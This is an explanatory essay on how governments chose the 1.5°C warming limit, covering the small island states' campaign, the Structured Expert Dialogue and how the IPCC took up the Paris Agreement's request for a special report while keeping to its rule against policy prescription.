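# The IPCC Special Report on 1.5°C: Scientific Assessment of a Limit Chosen by Governments

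## What a politically chosen warming limit is, and what the IPCC may say about it

The Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C (the Special Report) is a scientific assessment that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in October 2018. The IPCC is the international body through which governments review climate research. The Special Report compares the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming above the planet's pre-industrial temperature and examines how the world might limit warming to 1.5°C.

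Governments chose the 1.5°C figure before the IPCC reported on it. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, they undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and at the same conference they invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C would mean. No scientific finding identified a point at which warming becomes unsafe, and by the IPCC's own account of its role, the panel could not have made one.

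The 1.5°C figure is a politically chosen limit, meaning a threshold that governments set through negotiation and did not derive from science alone. Scientists can estimate what happens to reefs, harvests or coastlines at each level of warming, but they have no more authority than anyone else to decide how much of that harm is too much. This division between estimating harm and judging what is acceptable has caused trouble ever since governments wrote the first climate treaty.

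### "Dangerous" interference

That treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, whose member governments, the "parties", meet yearly at a Conference of the Parties (COP). In Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the parties set the "ultimate objective" of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They added that they should reach this level soon enough to let ecosystems adapt naturally, keep food production from being threatened and allow sustainable economic development. They did not specify a concentration or a temperature.

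Facts alone cannot settle whether a given amount of warming is dangerous. Suppose two governments agreed on all its effects, including that the sea would cover certain atoll villages and that farmers in some cold region would gain a longer growing season. They could still disagree about whether the warming was dangerous, because they would be weighing different people's losses. They could also agree that the warming carried a one-in-twenty chance of losing an ice sheet, yet disagree about whether to run that risk.

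The IPCC took this view itself in *Climate Change 2001* (2001), which says that science can supply essential evidence but that decisions about what is dangerous are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". One practical reason it gives is that the basis for the judgement differs between regions, since it depends on local impacts and on a society's capacity to adapt and to cut emissions. In the longer version of the same answer, the IPCC listed five "reasons for concern": risks to unique and threatened systems, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, their aggregate size, and large-scale, high-impact events. No single measure, such as money, captures all five, so anyone who wants one number has to decide how much each counts.

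Six years later the IPCC (2007) described interpreting Article 2 as a two-part task. Scientists assess which impacts might accompany each level of warming, and policymakers then judge which impacts, at which likelihoods, count as dangerous. The answer can change when the science, values or political priorities change. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the clause's history, supports this view with its finding that different examples of dangerous change suggest a range of warming limits.

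### How 2°C became the reference limit

Article 2 contained no number, so others supplied one. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, searched scientific papers, expert reports and negotiating texts for the source of the 2°C limit but found no clear origin. An early use came in the late 1970s, when the American economist William Nordhaus took a doubling of carbon dioxide, together with a 2°C rise, as a reference case for weighing the costs and benefits of climate policy. Piers Forster, in *1.5°C*, recalls Nordhaus's claim that warming beyond 2°C would take the world past anything a human civilisation had experienced. Cointe and colleagues interpret Nordhaus's choice as a modelling convenience, not a position on how much warming is acceptable.

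The idea of 2°C as an upper limit emerged at an expert conference in Bellagio, Italy, in 1987. In 1990, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute set out to define dangerous warming. Soon afterwards, Vellinga and Swart proposed a "traffic light" system for grading climate risk and put the threshold of danger at 2°C. Cointe and colleagues interpret this too as a more or less arbitrary value that served to illustrate a method. Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, likewise traces the limit to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s.

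Climate modelling helped keep the 2°C figure in use. Modellers had long compared their models by asking how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, a quantity called climate sensitivity. For decades their answers lay between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with a best guess of 2.5°C to 3°C. The 2°C figure fell within that range and was usually paired with a doubled concentration, about 550 parts per million (ppm). The match was loose, since at the best guess a doubling would cause more than 2°C of warming. Climate sensitivity also cannot establish how much warming to accept, because it only describes how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

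In 1996, the Council of the European Union declared that the world should warm by no more than 2°C above its pre-industrial temperature, and that concentrations below 550 ppm should guide governments' efforts to cut emissions. Cointe and colleagues quote an IPCC working group, which explained in 2001 that earlier studies had used 550 ppm as a benchmark, perhaps because politicians referred to it so often. The working group added, "It does not imply an agreement upon desirability of stabilization at this level." Researchers were studying the number because governments used it, and governments could then cite a growing body of research on it.

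The Copenhagen Accord, the political text from the 2009 climate summit, refers to "the scientific view" that the temperature increase should stay below 2°C. Individual experts had proposed such a ceiling, but there had been no full scientific assessment of what was safe, as Forster notes. Cointe and colleagues found no point at which scientists as a body had clearly recommended 2°C. In the Cancun Agreements of 2010, the parties made "below 2°C" their long-term goal. They also agreed to review whether it was adequate and to consider 1.5°C, for which small island states had been campaigning.

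### What the number measures

In Paris, governments did not define "global average temperature" or say which years count as pre-industrial, so the IPCC had to define both before it could assess the limit. Allen, Dube and colleagues (2018), in *Framing and Context*, the opening chapter of the Special Report, defined warming at a given moment as the difference between the average temperature over the 30 years centred on that moment and the average for 1850–1900. They combined air temperatures over land with sea surface temperatures and removed short-term natural fluctuations, such as the cooling after a large volcanic eruption. They chose 1850–1900 because it is the earliest period with near-global observations, but it only approximates pre-industrial conditions, since the world may have warmed by up to 0.2°C between the eighteenth century and those years.

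By this definition, the decade 2006–2015 was 0.87°C warmer than 1850–1900, and human-caused warming reached about 1°C in 2017. A 30-year window centred on a recent date extends into the future, so the Special Report assumes that the current trend will continue through the years that have not yet happened.

One hot month or year above 1.5°C does not mean that the world has reached the limit. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, put average warming for 2003–2022 at 1.03°C, with individual years ranging from 0.81°C to 1.27°C. In a world that had warmed by exactly 1.5°C, temperatures would fluctuate equally above and below that level. Allen and colleagues cite a calculation that for any one year to have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing 1.5°C, the world would have to hold long-term warming to about 1.31°C. However, the Met Office points out that a plain 20-year average would confirm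 the crossing of the limit about ten years late.

Small choices of method matter when the limits being compared are only half a degree apart. In its next full assessment, in 2021, the panel revised its estimate of warming up to the decade 2006–2015 from 0.87°C to 0.94°C. Although neither the climate of that decade nor the treaty limit had changed, the warming left before 1.5°C fell from 0.63°C to 0.56°C. According to the caption to the IPCC's *Figure Cross-Chapter Box CLIMATE.2*, the impacts that the Special Report had assigned to 1.5°C now correspond to 1.57°C.

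Nobody has located a physical threshold at 1.5°C, with safety on one side and disaster on the other. Each tenth of a degree matters both below and above the limit, as coral reefs show. Reefs were already suffering at 1°C, and Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018), in *Summary for Policymakers*, projected that they would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Real thresholds may exist elsewhere in the climate system. *Summary for Policymakers* warned, with medium confidence, that instabilities in the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets might begin at around 1.5°C to 2°C and could raise the sea by several metres over hundreds to thousands of years.

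### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. The Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *About IPCC* explains that the panel reviews published literature and does no research of its own. For the Special Report, the authors relied mainly on peer-reviewed work available by 15 May 2018, and used reports from governments, industry and research institutes largely where peer-reviewed work was lacking. Allen and colleagues acknowledge in the opening chapter that this method has a built-in weakness because, with some exceptions, researchers have published little from the places most vulnerable to climate change.

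Governments and scientists have different powers over the text. Under the procedures the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the elected officers of the panel's working groups select authors from these nominees and other experts. The authors draft the chapters. Outside experts review them first, and then governments and experts review them together. Finally, governments "accept" the chapters, which means that they consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content.

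Government delegates discuss and agree every line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read, in a process called "approval". They did this for the Special Report in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018*, 2018). The summary has to agree with the chapters, and the panel consults the chapters' coordinating authors to check this. But authors may also alter accepted chapters afterwards to match the summary, so wording that governments negotiate can enter the scientists' text. For *Inside the IPCC* (2024), O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck watched the panel at work over a five-year report cycle and conducted more than 200 interviews. They found that delegates edit towards consensus, which sometimes makes the text less clear, and that the same laborious process gives the summary its authority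 with governments.

The authors attach standard labels to their findings. A confidence level, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, expresses how good the evidence is and how far different lines of evidence agree. A separate scale covers probability. On it, "likely" means a chance of more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90%, and "virtually certain" more than 99%. The authors used both scales in the summary, where they wrote with high confidence that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Whether that condition holds depends on what people do.

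Research on 1.5°C was still limited in 2018, so many key findings in the Special Report carry a confidence level but no probability. Allen and colleagues write in the opening chapter that whether a risk counts as high at 1.5°C may depend strongly on how the world gets there, for instance by cutting emissions early or by removing carbon dioxide later. The claim that a risk is substantially higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C can be much more robust.

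### Policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive

In a statement on its principles and procedures, the IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The formal rule is in the older principles that govern its work (IPCC, 1998), which required reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" but allowed authors to deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that bear on particular policies.

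In practice the rule forbids authors to recommend a goal or tell governments which measures to adopt. They may describe the impacts at each level of warming, estimate what a policy would cost, and work out what would have to happen for the world to meet a goal that someone else has set. For example, they may write "Risks are higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C" or "To stay within 1.5°C, emissions would have to fall this fast", but not "Governments should therefore stay within 1.5°C", even if most readers would draw that conclusion.

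The IPCC's separation of science from policy was looser at first. Martin Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that during the panel's first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, one of its working groups was a place to debate policy options. Several developing countries objected to designing climate policy in a body where experts from rich countries outnumbered their own. Governments moved the treaty negotiations to a separate committee in 1990, and the IPCC came to see itself more clearly as a scientific body. Mahony argues that the line between policy relevance and policy prescription has nonetheless kept shifting, because authors, reviewers and governments have to renegotiate it as the science and the politics change.

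His main example is a chart that IPCC authors devised for the 2001 assessment, later known as the "burning embers". They drew a column for each reason for concern, with colour that deepened towards red as temperature rose. They wanted to help policymakers make their own judgement about danger, but someone still had to decide where the red began, and reviewers objected to the result. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying the evidence could support a judgement of danger came too close to prescription. Others complained that the chart showed danger starting at too high a temperature. At the next assessment, a US reviewer found the chapter so normative that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted closer engagement with the 2°C limit.

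The dispute resumed in the next assessment, when the authors proposed a version of the chart that related the risks more closely to 1.5°C and 2°C. At the session to approve the summary, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the chart would look scientifically neutral. Those same governments had already adopted 2°C as their official goal in Cancun.

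## How small island states put 1.5°C on the agenda, 2008–2015

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) led the campaign for a limit below 2°C. Island and low-lying coastal countries founded it in 1990 to negotiate as a group at the UN. Its 39 members and five observers make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, but they have only about 5% of the world's population and produce a few percent of its greenhouse gas emissions. *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) describes a very mixed group. Singapore is wealthy, Haiti and Tuvalu are among the least developed countries, and Guyana is on the South American mainland. AOSIS members nevertheless agreed on a common position and made up for their small size by winning allies and press attention. Ourbak dealt with low-lying countries on behalf of the French presidency of the Paris conference, so this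 is a sympathetic insider's account.

### From the first demand to the Cancun review clause

In 2008 AOSIS commissioned research on the question and began arguing that the world should keep warming below 1.5°C. A few weeks before the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, the government of the Maldives held a cabinet meeting underwater to show what rising seas would mean for the country. At the summit the islands campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, more than 100 countries supported it, including the African bloc. Tillman Thomas, the prime minister of Grenada, spoke for AOSIS on 16 December and asked leaders to protect low-lying nations from being "swept away in the king wave of climate change".

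Two days later, the summit ended with an accord based on a 2°C limit, which 141 countries later supported. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* reports that calls for 1.5°C were largely confined to the hallways of the conference centre. Thomas had demanded it from the podium, but the islands had little influence over the final text.

The small island states did better in Cancun in 2010. Fischlin's *A new science-policy interface* (2016) reports that governments agreed to pursue the 2°C goal only on condition that they would review it periodically. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), they would assess whether the goal was adequate, given the convention's objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and whether the world was making progress towards the goal. In the first review,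 from 2013 to 2015, they would also consider strengthening the goal, "including in relation to a temperature rise of 1.5 °C".

This clause obliged the parties to consider a lower limit but left them free to reject it. It still mattered because the review gave the islands an official occasion to reopen the question while support for 2°C was growing elsewhere, even among people who thought that limit too high. In 2012 the American climate campaigner Bill McKibben called 2°C "far too lenient" but built a campaign around it because it was the one figure governments had accepted and could be held to.

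### What the islands argued

The island states' main argument was that 2°C of warming threatened their survival. An atoll is a ring of low coral islands, where a modest rise in sea level can flood homes and spoil the fresh water underground. Hans-Otto Pörtner, an IPCC scientist who spoke during the review, estimated that the long-term rise in sea level might stay below one metre at 1.5°C and might exceed one metre at 2°C. For a large country with high ground, that difference means expensive coastal defences and some lost land, but a country made up only of atolls has no higher ground to move its people to.

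Coral reefs protect the coasts of small islands from waves and support fishing and tourism. In June 2014, Pörtner told delegates that protecting at least half of the world's reefs would require limiting warming to between 1.1°C and 1.4°C, even without accounting for ocean acidification. Six months later, he said that up to half might remain intact at 1.5°C. The two estimates do not quite agree, and by the first, 1.5°C would be too warm to protect half the reefs. AOSIS therefore had some reason to ask, as it often did, for "well below" 1.5°C.

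Island states also objected to how others counted their losses. If villagers move inland before the sea floods their homes, an analyst may record a successful adaptation. One delegate told the IPCC's experts that forced relocation was not an option for their country, because it would fundamentally change how people lived and what they valued. By 2015, Fiji was already planning to move about 45 villages to higher ground, and it still called for a limit below 1.5°C.

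The islands also appealed to responsibility, arguing that countries which had grown rich on fossil fuels should not settle on a limit convenient for themselves and leave others to bear the harm. The IPCC's Ramón Pichs-Madruga reminded delegates that many of the people most vulnerable to climate change have done the least to cause it. This argument supports a lower limit, but not 1.5°C specifically. The islands were already suffering damage at 0.85°C, the warming that the IPCC reported at the time, so the same reasoning could justify an even lower figure. Any number they proposed also had to take some account of what the large emitters could still achieve.

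AOSIS also had a financial interest. It wanted the new treaty to recognise "loss and damage", meaning harm from climate change that people cannot avoid by adapting. Many developed countries feared this would expose them to compensation claims. A lower limit could strengthen such claims, because the world would breach it sooner.

### The case for staying at 2°C

A government could accept that all these losses were real and still object to the lower limit, for example because it doubted that the world could meet it. Jason Lowe of the Hadley Centre, a British climate research institute, told delegates in June 2013 that there was little time left to act, even for a 50% chance of staying below 2°C. The world could meet the 1.5°C limit only with a lower probability or through an overshoot, in which temperatures exceed the limit and later return below it. At a later session, one party said the world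 had little chance of achieving 1.5°C at all.

Cost was a related objection. The IPCC's experts explained that 1.5°C would require the same technologies as 2°C, but that countries would have to deploy them faster and reduce their energy demand earlier, which would cost more. They could not tell governments how much more, because the IPCC reported costs only for goals that several modelling teams had studied side by side, and no such comparison existed for 1.5°C.

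Developing countries had particular reasons for caution. China wanted the review to examine how cutting emissions would affect their economies. An IPCC expert acknowledged that some of the technologies and policies needed for 1.5°C might make it harder to reduce poverty. Large plantations of energy crops, for example, could compete with food production for land. But concern for development could also be a reason to support 1.5°C. Many of the world's poorest countries supported the islands, and Bruno Sekoli of Lesotho, who chaired the group of least developed countries at Copenhagen, warned that 2°C would leave millions of people facing hunger, disease, floods and water shortages.

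Countries that rely on oil, gas or coal had another concern, which was that a lower temperature limit may leave more of their reserves unsold. Article 4 of the climate convention lists economies that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels among those whose needs the parties should consider. Any temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can emit while keeping a stated chance of staying under that limit. Ottmar Edenhofer, an IPCC economist, told delegates that fossil fuels were plentiful and that the constraint this century was the limited room in the atmosphere. Saudi Arabia, a leading oil exporter, later resisted attempts to draw a substantive conclusion from the review. Oil income is a plausible motive, but the reported Saudi objections were procedural.

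The European Union, which had endorsed 2°C since the 1990s, defended the limit in terms of risk. Its representative told the first session of the review that people could manage the risks of 1–2°C of warming by adapting, but that the risks were significant at 2–3°C and potentially disastrous at 3–4°C. Another participant asked what justified the line between "manageable" and "significant", and whether it applied to the whole world or to particular regions; an atoll country might well have set it at a lower temperature.

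### How the Structured Expert Dialogue worked

At their 2012 conference in Doha, the parties created the Structured Expert Dialogue to give the review a sound scientific basis. Ourbak and Magnan credit AOSIS with initiating it. The parties appointed Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji of China as co-facilitators. They held four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, alongside other UN climate talks, and any party or observer organisation could attend.

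Parties sent in questions beforehand, which the co-facilitators used to prepare guiding questions and choose experts. At each session the experts gave short presentations and then answered delegates' questions. The organisers broadcast the proceedings, and the co-facilitators published a summary of each session. Fifty-three experts gave 60 presentations, and another 20 joined the discussions. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, and others came from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank and regional centres in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Parties asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers. Fischlin had hoped to limit presentations to a third of the 34.5 hours available. They ran over, but discussion still took up more than half the time. Fischlin considered this essential so that delegates could ask follow-up questions.

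The first session, in Bonn, began with a disagreement over evidence. AOSIS asked for an assessment of the risks at several levels of warming, including 1.5°C, and wanted the review to use regional studies as well as the IPCC's reports, particularly for small countries. The Swiss representative wanted to base the review on the IPCC's work and warned against "cherry-picking" data. Some parties wanted regional and national information to have equal standing with the IPCC's findings. An IPCC expert later partly supported them, pointing out that the most vulnerable regions often have the least published research.

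By the third session, in June 2014, delegates were pressing the experts on how 1.5°C differed from 2°C. The experts replied that they had very little literature to go on. One suggested that this was because many scientists did not know policymakers were discussing 1.5°C. Researchers had concentrated on other levels of warming, much as earlier modellers had concentrated on the 550 ppm benchmark that politicians used. This put the islands at a disadvantage, because they had to argue for a lower limit that few researchers had studied.

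The IPCC's authors tried to work around the gap. They had graded 102 key risks from very low to very high, both for 2030–2040 and for a world 2°C warmer at the end of the century. Since they expected about 1.5°C of warming in the earlier period, they used it as a stand-in for a 1.5°C world. Katharine Mach, who presented the analysis in Lima in December 2014, counted each step between grades as one "unit of risk". On average, the risks were about half a unit higher at 2°C, as they would be if, for example, half of them rose by one grade and the rest did not change.

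Mach warned delegates not to read too much into this figure. The analysis compared two periods about 50 years apart, and changes unrelated to the climate could raise or lower the risks between them. The IPCC had also not designed its assessment to compare 1.5°C with 2°C. One delegate asked how coral reef losses could go from half to all while the overall risk rose by only half a point. The expert replied that 2°C would marginalise the reefs but not necessarily wipe them out. The expert added that the risk might rise much more in the affected regions than globally, which made the global average a poor guide for the countries that had asked for the comparison.

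### Whose losses count

At the first session, Chris Field, co-chair of the IPCC's working group on impacts, restated the panel's position that science alone cannot determine how much warming is dangerous. He divided that judgement into four questions: which impacts to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability and for whom.

Petra Tschakert, an IPCC author who specialised in livelihoods and poverty, took up the last of Field's questions in Lima. The organisers had asked Tschakert whether the 2°C goal would prevent "unacceptable consequences" for sustainable development. Tschakert went through the IPCC's reasons for concern and described the people facing the risks. Indigenous communities in the Arctic and the Bolivian highlands were already feeling the effects of 0.8°C of warming. At 2°C, indigenous peoples would risk losing land and cultural heritage, and extreme weather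 would endanger people too poor to move out of its way.

In the category for total global impacts, the economic damage at 2°C looked moderate, but Tschakert explained that the poor "are too poor to come up in the statistics". A family that loses a small herd may lose everything it owns without any visible effect on national income. Adding up losses in money therefore gives more weight to people who have more money, which is a choice about whose losses matter. Tschakert suggested that a possible yardstick was the point at which local conditions become unacceptable, which no global average could reveal. Tschakert did not propose a different global limit.

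Her yardstick gives due weight to the people affected, but it would be hard to use in a treaty. Different communities would reach that point at different levels of warming, and some had arguably reached it already. Negotiators would still have had to decide how many communities the world should allow to reach it.

One delegate said that the impacts at home were already catastrophic and was not convinced by the IPCC's rating of their uneven distribution as only a "moderate" risk. An expert answered that the rating depended partly on how many causal links the IPCC had been able to assess, and that the IPCC could not trace every link in every country. Another delegate asked how the rating could be moderate when the IPCC's own chapter on Africa described high risks there. The experts explained that the global rating was an average that hid regional differences.

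Some questions seemed designed to put an answer on the official record. One delegate quoted from the IPCC's chapter on poverty and asked the experts to confirm that 2°C was a substantial threat to sustainable development in the most vulnerable countries, which they did. The experts were more guarded when a party asked how to judge the goal given countries' past and present emissions. One said that determining what the goal should be was outside the IPCC's mandate, and another said that the IPCC could not make a value judgement about historical responsibility.

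### Whether the Dialogue moved from assessing to advising

In May 2015, the co-facilitators, Fischlin and Zou, published the "factual report" that the parties had asked for, with ten main messages. They concluded that a temperature limit served its purpose well, and that judging whether 2°C was adequate required value judgements at local and regional as well as global level. They rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe, because significant impacts were already occurring. They proposed that governments treat 2°C as a "defence line", an upper limit to be "stringently defended", and added that less warming would be preferable.

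The co-facilitators described the science on 1.5°C as "less robust" in the heading of their tenth message, but still called for efforts to "push the defence line as low as possible". They explained that a limit of 1.5°C would avoid or reduce risks to food production, coral reefs and frozen regions, and would reduce the risk from rising seas. They also said it would cost more, involve a larger overshoot and require removing more carbon dioxide from the air, which could put pressure on land. They did not know whether the risks between 1.5°C and 2°C rose gradually or included sudden jumps, so they suggested that parties "may wish to take a precautionary route" and aim as far below 2°C as possible.

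The evidence in the report supports the claim that risks are lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, but the advice that governments should aim lower also depends on a judgement that the harm avoided is worth the extra cost and the risks of carbon dioxide removal. The co-facilitators described both sides but did not explain how they had weighed them. In their closing remarks, they switched from impersonal wording to stating their own view that parties "would profit from restating" the goal as a defence line.

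They could reply that they were applying a principle governments had already accepted. The parties to the climate convention agreed in Article 3 to take precautionary measures and not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. On this view, weak evidence about 1.5°C was a reason for care and did not count against the lower limit. But under the same article, measures should also be cost-effective, and it does not specify how much governments should pay for a given reduction in risk. The advice is reasonable under this principle, but it is not a scientific finding.

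The co-facilitators were also working for the parties, and the IPCC's rule against policy prescription did not govern their report. Fischlin describes the Dialogue as a place for "discussing policy options" and regards the two-way exchange as its main achievement, since experts learned what governments needed to know. During the sessions, the separation between scientific advice and policy prescription was less clear. Some IPCC experts declined to say what the goal should be, but another expert at the third session said it would be preferable to lower the limit to 1.5°C. The summary of the Lima session also records the view that there was value in "adopting a more stringent target".

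Even so, the co-facilitators recommended pushing the defence line "as low as possible" without specifying a number. This left governments to decide what was possible, and the report states that they might have to keep considering 1.5°C as more research appeared. The UN climate secretariat's announcement of the findings, *Report of Experts Dialogue on 2013-2015 Review Released*, lost some of this caution, because its sentence urging governments to push the defence line as low as possible omits the qualification about less robust science.

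### The demand for "well below 1.5°C"

Governments began arguing over the report as soon as they met to discuss it in Bonn in June 2015. Chiew writes in *2013-2015 review* that some countries warned others against picking and choosing from its findings. TWN, the news service of the Third World Network, reported that China and Saudi Arabia questioned why the parties needed a substantive decision rather than just a procedural one.

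The islands treated the report as support for their position. In September, AOSIS said that "well below 1.5 degrees Celsius" was the right global goal and cited "the UN's own scientific review" among its evidence, although the co-facilitators had not made so strong a claim. By then Tschakert had also moved beyond the careful language of the Lima session. Common Dreams quotes her as calling the risks at 2°C "utterly unacceptable" for poor and marginalised communities. In the same months, Pacific island leaders called for 1.5°C in their Suva Declaration, and Caribbean countries revived the old slogan in a campaign that enlisted artists and a poet from Saint Lucia.

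The draft treaty of 20 October 2015 gave three options in brackets, which negotiators use to mark text they have not agreed on: below 2°C, below 2°C or 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C. Negotiators had added the third as a separate option only that month. By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 100 countries supported 1.5°C, although Ourbak and Magnan report that the major emitters were strongly reluctant.

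The review that governments had promised in Cancun gave them no recommendation. *Unstructured Indecision*, an article in ECO, a newsletter that environmental groups published at the conference, blamed Saudi Arabia for objecting to a draft decision that still left three options for the long-term goal open. The parties had to settle the matter in the treaty negotiations, and eventually wrote both 1.5°C and 2°C into the text.

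## The Paris invitation and how the IPCC took it up

On 12 December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which contains the 1.5°C limit, and a conference decision, which contains the request to the IPCC. The Agreement is a treaty attached to the decision as an annex, and the UNFCCC's *Paris climate agreement* presents the two texts together.

In Article 2 of the treaty, governments spoke of "holding" warming to well below 2°C and of "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The second phrase describes only an attempt, so if the world passes 1.5°C, a government can still maintain that it tried. That defence would be harder to make at 2°C. The weaker wording made a compromise possible, in which the small island states and the least developed countries got 1.5°C into a treaty and the countries that had strongly opposed it accepted it as an aspiration. Governments also tightened the older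 limit, from "below 2°C" in the Cancun Agreements to "well below 2°C", but did not specify how far below.

Governments added in the Paris Agreement that limiting warming to 1.5°C "would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". They made this factual claim before the IPCC had assessed it. They had some basis for it in the Structured Expert Dialogue, although its co-facilitators had called the science on 1.5°C "less robust".

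### What governments asked for

In paragraph 21 of the decision, governments invited the IPCC to provide a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and on "related global greenhouse gas emission pathways". An emission pathway is a modelled course of future emissions and the resulting warming. Governments could only invite the IPCC to provide the report because it answers to its own members and the climate convention has no authority over it.

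In paragraph 21, governments asked the IPCC only to describe the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and set out how emissions would have to fall to limit warming to that level. They did not ask whether 1.5°C was the right limit, whether it was worth the cost or whether the world could still meet it. Leaving out the first two questions kept the request within the IPCC's rule against policy prescription. More surprisingly, a report could have met the request without comparing 1.5°C with 2°C, the comparison for which the Special Report became best known.

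In paragraph 17 of the same decision, governments noted with concern that countries' pledges would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030. To keep warming below 2°C, the world would have to reduce that to 40 billion tonnes. Governments had adopted the 1.5°C limit without a figure for the emissions it allowed, so they referred to "a level to be identified in the special report".

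Governments wanted the report by 2018 because they planned to hold a "facilitative dialogue" that year on their collective progress. They hoped the dialogue would lead countries to strengthen their nationally determined contributions, the climate pledges each country sets for itself under the Paris Agreement.

### Whether governments passed their dispute to scientists

Saudi Arabia opposed the invitation from the start. Other governments accepted it as part of the bargain over Article 2, and it let them stop arguing about 1.5°C for the rest of the conference. Some researchers therefore think that governments, unable to settle the dispute themselves, were passing it to scientists. The political scientist Felix Schenuit calls this kind of move "political venue shopping".

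This reading explains why the invitation was useful in Paris, but it explains only part of the dispute. Governments had already chosen the number, and they knew that the IPCC could not tell them whether they had chosen well. They had not settled how seriously to take a limit they had promised only to pursue. A scientific report could influence that decision by showing how much more harm 2°C of warming would cause than 1.5°C, and how quickly emissions would have to fall. It would also keep the lower limit under discussion for another three years, which may be one reason an opponent of the limit would object to the report.

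An earlier request had gone worse for the IPCC. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries could count some of the carbon absorbed by their forests and soils towards their emission targets, but negotiators had left key terms such as "reforestation" undefined. In June 1998, the convention's scientific advisory body asked the IPCC for a special report on land use and forests. The United States and several other industrial countries wanted flexible definitions, while the European Union and many developing countries wanted strict ones. The definitions would affect how much each country had to cut its emissions, so delegates tried to steer the report at every stage, from its terms of reference to its findings, and all sides complained that its authors were prescribing policy. The session to approve the summary in May 2000 was almost as contentious as the treaty negotiations. *Rigorous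 and Relevant* (Provost, 2019), a history of the IPCC's special reports, gives a more favourable account, noting that negotiators had postponed their debate on definitions until the report was ready and reached agreement the year after it appeared. The report dealt with a choice that governments had not yet made, and favouring any definition would have helped one side. By the time the IPCC began work on 1.5°C, governments had made the main choice, and no country's legal obligations depended on the findings.

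### How the IPCC accepted the request

The IPCC has written special reports since 1994, when it prepared one for the climate convention's first conference. In 2003 it adopted rules for choosing between requests, which put its full assessments first and rank requests from the climate convention above those from other organisations. The panel may also choose topics itself. Before agreeing to a report, it should consider whether there is enough literature, whether experts and money are available, and whether the report would be timely. The panel intended these rules as non-binding guidance.

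In February 2015, ten months before the Paris conference, the IPCC had decided to choose its next special reports together and asked governments and observer organisations for ideas. It received 31 proposals from 27 sources and treated the Paris invitation as one of them. The co-chairs of its three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and emission cuts, sorted the proposals into nine themes. They checked, among other things, whether a topic mattered to at least two working groups and whether a recent special report had already covered it. They favoured four themes: land, oceans and ice, cities, and emission pathways, which included 1.5°C. The IPCC's elected scientific leadership, the bureau, recommended accepting the Paris invitation along with at least one other topic.

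Formally, 1.5°C was competing with 30 other proposals, but there was little doubt about the outcome because the governments that had issued the invitation in Paris were also the members of the panel. However, the request fit poorly with one of the 2003 criteria, because there was very little literature on 1.5°C. The IPCC has a shorter format, the technical paper, but it can use only material from earlier IPCC reports, which had hardly covered the subject. The panel therefore had to either decline or agree to assess research that mostly did not exist yet.

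The IPCC accepted the invitation at its session in Nairobi from 11 to 13 April 2016, which 264 people from 117 countries attended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–13 April 2016* (2016). Delegates broadly supported the 1.5°C report but argued over how many others to add, since some feared that three special reports would overload the authors. ICLEI, a network of local governments, was lobbying for a report on cities. Its *Updates on #CitiesIPCC Campaign* describes a smaller negotiating group that met until 10:30 pm on 12 April and for most of the next day. The panel settled on three reports, covering 1.5°C, land, and oceans and ice, and postponed the one on cities to the next cycle.

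The Pacific Islands Development Forum's *Milestone Achievement for Progress Towards Special Climate Report on 1.5°C* (2016) celebrated the decision on behalf of the island states and said it had overcome strong opposition from some scientists.

According to the IPCC's history of the report, the panel accepted the invitation in Nairobi but expanded it, tying the subject to "strengthening the global response to the threat of climate change", sustainable development and the fight against poverty. It took this language almost word for word from Article 2 of the Paris Agreement. The report therefore had to cover how cutting emissions quickly would affect poor people, as well as how warming would affect them. The word "strengthening" also implies that the response should be stronger. The IPCC took that aim from a treaty that governments had already adopted, though a reader who did not know this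 could easily mistake it for the IPCC's own recommendation.

### What the scoping paper left open

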